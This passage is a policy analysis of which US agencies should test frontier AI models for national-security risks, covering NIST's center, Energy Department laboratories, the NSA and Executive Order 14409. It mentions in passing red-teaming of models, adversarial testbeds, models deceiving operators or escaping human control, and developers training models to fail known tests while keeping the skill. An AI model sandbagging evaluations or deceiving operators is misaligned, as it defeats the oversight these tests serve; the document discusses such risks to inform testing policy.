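- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and its founders allowed for other fields. Members were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

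When the taskforce was set up, Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that Trump's plan to repeal Biden's order left the institute's future in doubt. But the taskforce survived and grew, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. The summary of NIST's original announcement named six bodies, so membership has nearly doubled if NIST still counts agencies the same way. NIST's update does not list the new members, so it is unclear whether they include the Treasury, which Executive Order 14409 made a joint lead on classified hacking tests.

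The taskforce appears, from its public description, to have no power over its members and no budget of its own. Each member agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, and can presumably withdraw them. NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out the national security memorandum of October 2024, which may no longer be in force. The taskforce has continued to grow under Trump, which suggests that agencies find it useful even without a clear order to take part.

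Little is known about what the taskforce has produced. In May 2026 NIST reported that evaluators from across government "regularly provide feedback" through it, but did not name a finished benchmark or joint assessment. In an early account, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said it had sent two representatives, the head of its generative AI investment and a research psychologist who led a group on AI literacy (PNNL, 2024). Both already had other work at the laboratory. If the other nine laboratories did the same, the Department of Energy would have contributed about 20 people, most of them probably part-time.

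The TRAINS Taskforce is the best evidence that a civilian chair can bring the NSA and the weapons laboratories into one group. It is less clear whether the chair can lead them when they disagree. Two founding members, the NSA and CISA, now help lead the classified hacking tests, while the chair's department is only consulted.

### NIST's other testing program

NIST also runs the AI Technology Evaluation, the testbed it opened to developers of models for science and public safety. The testbed measures how well a model does a useful task, such as analyzing images in genomics, and needs only a developer willing to submit a model. The center instead looks for abilities that could threaten national security, and may need an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

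The two programs' results also have different users. A laboratory that contributes data to the testbed wants to know which model to choose, while the center's findings go mainly to the developer and to officials concerned with security. The programs therefore do not duplicate each other in GAO's sense, even though one agency runs both and each tests AI models.

Supporters of a NIST lead see the testbed as a small example of what the agency does well. Unseen test data would help the center too, because a developer that returns with a new model every few months may learn, even without trying, what kinds of questions to expect. The center should find it easier to borrow the testbed designers' methods because they are in the same agency. But the testbed's first tasks give NIST no experience with classified information.

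### Putting the center in statute

The center's supporters want Congress to establish it by law, so that a Commerce Secretary cannot abolish it with a memo. Their most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it to gather comments before introducing a bill, on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

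The draft would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director. The center would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, develop testing methods and voluntary standards, and help other agencies with their own evaluations. The draft does not expressly require the Secretary to put the center inside NIST. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office places it only "within the Department of Commerce".

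Several other agencies would have a say, but none would have a veto:

| Task | Who decides | Whom they must consult or work with |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the center | Secretary of Commerce | The White House science office; the secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security |
| Developing evaluation methods | The center's director | The same four, plus members of the intelligence community |
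| Running a joint testbed program | Secretary of Energy and the head of NIST | National Science Foundation |

The section on the center includes the NSA only as part of the intelligence community, without naming it. It guarantees the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Executive Order 14409 gives the center no such rights.

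One cross-reference in the draft looks like a mistake. The director must consult the other agencies when developing evaluation methods and when conducting certain "evaluations and assessments", but the paragraph cited for those evaluations is about international standards. Read literally, the draft requires consultation on the methods but not on the tests themselves. A later version could easily correct this, and the security agencies would have good reason to ask for the correction.

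A more serious difficulty is that the draft would make the center partly a regulator. The center would license private auditors to check the largest developers, receive their reports, and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It could also charge those developers fees. Companies that trust the center because it has no power over them might become more guarded. Apparently to address this problem, the draft would forbid any government to use information a company had shared with the center to regulate the company's related activity.

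The same provision bars the center from publishing such information without the company's consent. A score the center produces itself is arguably not information the company provided, but a company that disliked its score could dispute this. The director would have to publish periodic, redacted summaries of the private auditors' findings, but a hospital that wanted the result for one model might still not get it. The draft therefore supports the argument for a single point of contact better than the argument for public results.

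The joint testbed program would let Commerce use the National Laboratories' computers, including classified testbeds where necessary. Commerce would have to pay for them under an agreement, unless its Secretary waived the requirement as necessary for the department's mission. The Secretary would also have to ensure the program did not duplicate the laboratories' existing work. These provisions would make Commerce the stronger partner in a nominally joint program, and the Energy Department might well object to the waiver.

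ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to pass the House. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it. The draft would also override many state laws on AI development, so even people who support the center have a reason to oppose the draft.

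Obernolte has since introduced parts of the plan as separate bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which he introduced on June 18 with four cosponsors, would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that members put off a dispute over funding, which the bill sets at $20 million a year, down from $100 million in the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 and which covers audits, transparency and incident reports. The committee vote is the clearest sign that a permanent civilian center has support in both parties. It does not settle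 whether the center should lead the other agencies, and a committee can easily agree on a center while leaving its budget and powers for later.

### The turnover of directors

An obvious objection to a NIST lead is that the center has trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, experience that might have helped the center work with the National Laboratories. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director on top of his existing job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the center still had none.

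A Commerce official said that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. That makes his departure look less like a crisis, but it offers little reassurance about the job's stability. Fall was the public face of the May agreements, and he left less than three months later. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model wants to know who will be responsible for it, and the NSA is unlikely to defer to a civilian chair who may soon leave.

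Supporters reply that the instability comes from the center's weak legal position, which a statute would fix. A law would give the center fixed duties and make its budget easier to defend. It would probably also help with recruiting, since a good candidate has little reason to take a job that the next Secretary can redefine or abolish. The draft Great American AI Act would let the Secretary pay technical experts well above the normal federal scale.

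The draft would do less to protect the director. The Commerce Secretary would choose the director without Senate confirmation, and the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The draft sets a deadline for the first appointment but no penalty for missing it, and it sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves. A Secretary could still legally fire one director, let another resign and leave the post to an acting head.

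The section that creates the center would also expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, while the joint testbed program would last for seven. Congress could fix this fairly easily by authorizing the center for longer, giving its director a fixed term and requiring a report to the center's oversight committees if the director is dismissed.

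## The case for the Energy Department's laboratories

The Commerce Department's center borrows specialists from the National Laboratories, and some senators would rather have the laboratories run the tests themselves. The laboratories are large, permanent institutions that do not depend on one director. Contractors operate nearly all of them, so the federal pay scale does not limit what they can offer a computer scientist. Triad National Security, for example, operates Los Alamos.

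Supporters point to the laboratories' computers, staff with security clearances, and knowledge of weapons. The Department of Energy AI Act, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, cites in its findings the department's decades of leadership in supercomputing, the classified computers that help maintain the nuclear stockpile, and the world's "foremost datasets" on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons.

The case for the laboratories is very strong for nuclear weapons, because the department controls access to the design secrets and its staff can decide how much to tell a company. Without their help, a developer that wants to block dangerous nuclear advice may have no lawful way to learn which advice is dangerous.

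The argument is weaker for biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can grow biological agents with common equipment, whereas governments can control the material for a nuclear weapon. Much of the relevant knowledge is in universities and companies. However, the National Laboratories have working biology laboratories on the same sites as people with security clearances, which is useful for testing whether a novice can carry out a procedure by hand.

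### The claim about computing

Senator Ben Ray Luján's office claims, in its summary of the TEST AI Act, that no agency other than the Energy Department has enough computing power for advanced AI. Luján represents New Mexico, which has two of the department's weapons laboratories, and co-chaired the Senate National Labs Caucus with Dick Durbin, the bill's cosponsor. The claim is worth checking with some rough arithmetic.

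The department's fastest supercomputers do more than 10^18 operations a second. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 10^18 operations a second, that much training would take a little over three years. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which these machines do much faster, so the department might be able to complete in months a training run that few other agencies could attempt.

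Testing a model takes far less computation than training one. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word or piece of a word it processes. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters at a time, and testers give it 1,000 hard problems, with ten attempts at each and 100,000 words or pieces of words per attempt. The test would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the training threshold. An agency could rent enough servers for that or use the developer's. The Commerce center has run its evaluations without a supercomputer program of its own.

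Other agencies also have large computers. The Defense Department runs supercomputers for its own research, and the NSA does not disclose how much computing it has. The leading AI companies have enough computing to give some away. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits to the Energy Department's main AI program, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI.

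The claim therefore seems roughly right about building an advanced model in a civilian agency but wrong about most testing. It is more persuasive for tests that involve nuclear secrets, which have to run on classified computers that the developer's model can be copied onto. However, the NSA and the Defense Department also have classified computers, though they lack the Energy Department's authority over the secrets.

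### The Department of Energy AI Act

In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then chair of the Senate Energy Committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed the Department of Energy AI Act. It would have given the department 180 days to start a central AI program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology. The program would have collected training data, built computers, developed models and adapted them to the department's missions.

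The clause on computing covered the testbeds, which were to be "early-stage" facilities for trying out new hardware, software and algorithms, so their main purpose was to help the department develop technology. Another clause gave the department three years to set up research on AI risks, reliability and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), including classified data platforms.

At least eight research centers at the National Laboratories would have each received $30 million or more a year for five to seven years. The Secretary was to "minimize duplication" among them, which suggests the drafters expected some even within one department.

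The risk program came closest to the testing that CAISSI does now. The Secretary would have drawn up a list of AI risks relevant to the department's missions, covering at least whether a model could:

- produce information that the government classifies;
- help someone with nuclear weapons information, or with chemical, biological, radiological and infrastructure threats;
- help write malware;
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
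- deceive its operators, or act on its own against people's intentions.

These clauses did not require any company to hand over a model. The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years and reserved at least a tenth of it for education and training, but set no amount aside for the risk program. A secretary could have met the bill's terms by spending nearly all the money on building AI. A second Senate version, in September 2024, cut the authorization to $300 million a year, but neither version became law.

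### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went much further in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make testing at the Energy Department compulsory. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley complained that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

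The law covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies one for commercial use. Starting a training run is enough to bring a developer under it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The threshold would therefore be slow to change, while developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

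Covered developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department the system's code, training data and weights (the parameters that training produces). Nobody could release a covered system, including an open-source model, without meeting these duties. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum.

The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. But the bill also does not specify when a developer has finished taking part. A cautious secretary might argue that a company is not in compliance until the tests are over, and so use the duty to cooperate to delay a release. Both sides would probably want Congress to settle this, since a delay could cost a large company more than the minimum fine.

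The department would have 90 days to start the program. It would offer standardized, classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of human control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, deception of operators, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition or labor markets. The program's adversarial testers would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Independent outsiders would carry out classified assessments where feasible.

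Each developer would get a formal report. Within 360 days, Congress would get a plan for permanent federal oversight, with yearly updates. The program would develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill authorizes no money, and it does not mention NIST, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the NSA. If it passed as written, developers could face the new compulsory tests, CAISI's voluntary ones and the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, with no instruction on how to coordinate them.

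The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's prospects look poor. In mid-September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the House was about to recess until after the election. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted people who thought a different bill, by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

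Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, did not help the bill. Cruz chairs the committee, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wants NIST to set the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

The department's nuclear specialists have worked with Anthropic since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that National Nuclear Security Administration staff red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The company believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

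After a year of such tests, the nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic says its staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

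Checking the classifier was awkward because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency confirmed which ones were dangerous. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

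Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them almost half the time. In a million harmless conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic saw false alarms in real use when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them.

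The project is good evidence for the value of the laboratories. Government experts turned secret knowledge into something a company could use without publishing that knowledge, and it is hard to see who else could have written the list. The project provides less evidence about Claude, because Anthropic's account includes the classifier's scores but not the red-teaming results.

### The Los Alamos biology study

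Los Alamos and OpenAI tested whether a chatbot could help a novice do laboratory work, as opposed to answering questions about it. OpenAI supplied the models, and the laboratory designed the study and paid for it from its own research funds, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Over about three days, each participant had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, make them produce a precursor of insulin and prepare a sample for chemical confirmation.

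Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. This is weak evidence that the model helped, because if the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the same group about half the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but its description of the attempts accounts for only two.

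Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, and called their results "consistent with" AI raising people's skills. Five months earlier, the laboratory had written less carefully in its newsletter that the findings showed ways AI can raise people's skills.

The observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model mostly avoided this, but some users found that its long answers slowed the work. The researchers recommend splitting future tasks into stages, so that a person who fails one stage can still try the next and testers can see where the model makes a difference.

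Studies like this can take months to plan and run, while Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days of early access. The laboratories could arrange the volunteers, equipment and ethics approval in advance, but even then a study large enough to be convincing would probably finish after the model's release.

### Testbeds for the power grid

The laboratories also test AI for companies that want to use it. In April 2026, the department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for electric utilities, grid operators, their suppliers, and researchers (Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026).

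A user uploads a model and chooses from a set of attacks. For example, a utility might test whether slightly false sensor readings could cause large errors in a model's forecasts of electricity demand. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, whether it leaks private data, and how it performs when other things fail. Users can run the same attacks on every model, so a utility can compare two products before buying one.

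Mjölnir mainly tests whether an attacker could make a model fail, while the national security tests assess what an attacker could do with a model that works well. Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir, does some of both kinds of testing. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026), it tests language models, and AI agents built on them, in simulated power systems and industrial controls, for both defense and attack.

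Stormbreaker's users can change one thing at a time, such as an agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task steadily harder until the agent fails. This is a sensible way to address a weakness of fixed question sets, in which only the model varies. The department's announcements gave no results from either testbed, so it is too early to judge the testbeds by their findings.

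### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It focuses much more on using AI for science than on testing AI models. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by linking supercomputers, laboratories, data and AI. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists projects such as designing reactors faster and digitizing old nuclear records.

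By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The challenges announced then include childhood cancer, quantum computers and the design of weapons components, but testing whether commercial AI models are dangerous is not among them.

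NIST joined in August 2026 through a memorandum of understanding with the department's Office of Science. The two agencies plan to work together on biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST will also contribute two projects it runs with the nonprofit MITRE. One will use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other will build AI agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water plants and repair the damage. NIST's announcement does not mention its AI testing center or tests of developers' models, so the agreement is not evidence that the agencies have settled who tests what.

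Genesis could still help testing indirectly, because it pays for computers and for people who understand AI. It could also draw both away from testing, since a laboratory director with a deadline for a new reactor design has little reason to lend them for an evaluation.

### Testing what it promotes

Critics' main objection is that the department would be testing an industry that it promotes and depends on through Genesis. In December 2025, Anthropic was among 24 organizations that signed agreements to collaborate on Genesis, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to the $2.4 billion package of October 2026. The department might worry about losing a company's help if it reported a dangerous flaw in that company's model. Congress acted on a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both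 promoted and regulated nuclear power. The part that did research and promotion later went into the Energy Department.

Supporters can reply that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the department test AI and report to Congress, not regulate products by licensing them. They can add that Commerce also promotes the industry and that NIST has joined Genesis. Those last two points are a fair reason not to prefer Commerce for its independence, but they do not make the Energy Department independent.

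A better reply is that the department could separate the work. The National Nuclear Security Administration has its own head, separate from the under secretary who leads Genesis, although it also has Genesis projects. Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design nuclear weapons, have long reviewed each other's work and could also check each other's AI tests. Neither bill requires such a separation.

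### Outside access and everyday harms

Critics also doubt that a weapons laboratory can be open with the public. Hawley's office promised "real transparency", but the bill would have developers disclose information to the department, not the public. The department would run classified tests and would not have to publish the results, so a hospital choosing an AI system would learn little from them.

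The laboratories have been more open than this objection suggests. Los Alamos published its method in enough detail for others to criticize it, and utilities can use Mjölnir without learning any secrets. The department also runs 34 facilities that produce large amounts of open scientific data. Its AI tests on nuclear topics will stay mostly closed, as they would if any other organization ran them.

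The objection that the department lacks the right expertise is harder to answer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the department judge whether an AI system could seriously erode civil liberties, competition or labor markets. Its physicists and weapons designers have no special knowledge of whether a hiring program discriminates or a chatbot misleads customers. The department could hire people who do, or pay outside assessors, but then its existing staff and computers would be little reason to choose it.

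Supporters could instead accept a smaller role for the laboratories. The Manchin–Murkowski bill limited its list of risks to those within the department's own missions. An aide to the Commerce Committee's Democrats made a similar distinction when explaining Cantwell's framework to Roll Call. The aide said that tests for nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, while third-party testers might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Under such a division, the laboratories would lead the nuclear tests, help with biology, chemistry and the power grid, and leave discrimination and consumer harm to others.

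## The case for the national security agencies

If the weapons laboratories took the nuclear tests, another agency would still have to test models' hacking abilities, the risk that has driven federal AI policy since April 2026. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic released it only to selected partners. OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities to its own selected group, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos. In late April the NSA and the Commerce Department's center had it but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

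The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then proposed a center for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. Defense One (2026) reported that Commerce officials resisted. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, did not create the center, but it gave the most important decision to the director of the NSA.

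### Why the NSA

Supporters of an NSA lead argue first that cyberattacks are the more urgent threat. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network may need only a model, and can try a thousand hospitals at once, while making a biological weapon with a model's help still takes equipment, materials and some laboratory skill. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. He also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

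Supporters also argue that the NSA knows more than civilian testers about what attackers can already do, which a tester needs to know to judge whether a model is dangerous. If a foreign intelligence service can already break into a certain kind of router, a model that can do the same gives that service little. A model that can break into a system nobody has broken into before is much more worrying. Much of this knowledge comes from spying, so the NSA cannot put it in a public test.

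Publishing the tests would also help attackers and make the tests easier to game. A good hacking test uses unpublished software flaws, because a model may have read about published ones in training. Releasing the test would reveal those flaws to attackers. A developer could stay below the threshold by training a model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, opposes the NSA's control of the process, but she too expects that developers would game a public set of prompts and scoring rules almost immediately.

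The risk of gaming is a good reason to hide the test questions, but hiding them doesn't require the NSA. NIST already keeps the data in its AI Technology Evaluation secret without classifying it. The need for classified intelligence seems to me a stronger argument, since a tester without clearances cannot build a test on classified facts.

In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), Jen Roberts argues that measuring each new model's offensive capabilities before its release will give the United States a significant intelligence advantage. The NSA is well placed to use that advantage because its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). Companies therefore have a reason to be cautious about handing over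 unreleased models, since the tester may want to use them as well as measure them.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, as the Federal Register text sets them out. They work as follows:

1. The three leads (the Treasury, the NSA and CISA) had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to develop the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They had to consult NIST, the president's science adviser, and the White House chief of staff through the national cyber director.
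2. The NSA director determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. The three leads share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so no company can insist on seeing its own.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
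5. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
6. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The last three steps are voluntary. Section 3 disclaims any compulsory licensing, and the order sets no penalty for a developer who ignores the section. But a developer cannot opt out of the designation itself, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. The NSA can assess any model it can obtain, and the director can designate the model as covered without a request from the developer.

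The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners and sets no date for a public release, although many news reports described the period as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order also leaves "trusted partner" undefined, so the government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

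It is odd that the order omits the Energy Department, whose Stormbreaker testbed measures how well AI agents attack simulated power systems. Three days later, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that does name the Secretary of Energy. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs Energy, the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. That work is mainly meant to protect AI from attackers, and it gives Energy no say in the hacking threshold.

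### Access, time and computers

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. The framework that the leads were due to finish that month remains unpublished.

In August the White House told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Cairncross was promoting American open-source AI at a security conference the same day. The NSA can still download an open-weight model and test it after release, but by then attackers can download it too, and nobody can recall the copies. Testing before release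 therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one that stays on its developer's servers.

Thirty days may also be too short. In the Atlantic Council collection, Raul Brens Jr. notes that the government took about two months to organize a response to Mythos. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asks what happens if the 30 days end before testing is finished. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, at some legal and financial risk, as Anthropic's dispute with the government over export controls suggests.

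Classified tests must run on classified computers because testers cannot send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intelligence agencies' cloud networks faced a significant delay in getting Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, even with immediate funding. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not include the NSA at that time. A chip shortage would not stop the NSA from testing a model, but it could limit the number of attempts the model gets, which will make it look less dangerous than it is.

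### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a second coordinating body, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for software flaws, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

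Central review of reported software flaws might help a small bank with two technicians. If five AI models each produce hundreds of reports of possible flaws in the software the bank uses, the technicians cannot check them all. A central body could discard the false reports, merge the duplicates and send the bank a short list of urgent patches.

It is less clear why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse. CSIS suggests that the choice reflects concern for the financial sector and the personal role of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called an urgent meeting of financial executives after the Mythos announcement. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the Treasury brought. CISA and NIST have usually led this kind of work. The Congressional Research Service says the Treasury did not specifically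 request fiscal year 2027 money for the clearinghouse.

Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council points to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalog of software flaws, which has a record backlog and too little money. She says that CISA and NIST have already duplicated each other's work of adding details to reported flaws. If she is right, the order put a third agency in charge of work that CISA and NIST had not managed to divide.

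The order also has no rule for handling a flaw that the NSA finds while testing a model. The clearinghouse would want to fix it, while the NSA might want to keep it for spying. The government has an older interagency process for deciding when to tell a software company about a flaw, but the order does not connect the tests or the clearinghouse to it.

### From the May draft to the signed order

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 with technology executives around him, and called it off a few hours before. The draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. On testing, the two texts compare as follows:

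| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's voice | The director of NIST | The Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who determines what counts as a covered model | NSA director | NSA director |
| Compulsory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |

Accounts of who stopped the signing differ. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called Trump to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The industry was divided, since Anthropic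 and OpenAI had favored the voluntary tests.

The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Bessent and Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Sacks and AI companies had objected to 90 days, and some companies reportedly wanted 14 days. Trump approved 30 days once he felt that enough of the industry would accept it.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period in which the government can have a model to itself. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the language against licensing. That language was already in the May draft, so they had either won it earlier or were defending it. There is no similar report of a late fight over the NSA's role, and the wording of that role did not change between the draft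 and the final order.

### One official who sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, such as a scoring rule that misses a new kind of attack, nobody outside the process has the access needed to notice it.

The objection depends partly on how one reads an awkward sentence in the order. The order has the three leads develop the process and "determine the threshold", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, and the order never plainly assigns the decision on each model. Tillipman, Just Security and the Federation all take it to mean that the director also decides on each model. That seems more likely to be the intention, but the leads could adopt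 the literal reading and apply the threshold jointly.

The Federation's remedy is to have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These are private nonprofit or university organizations that do research for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. The Federation names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
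- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The Federation takes the idea from FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services for federal use.

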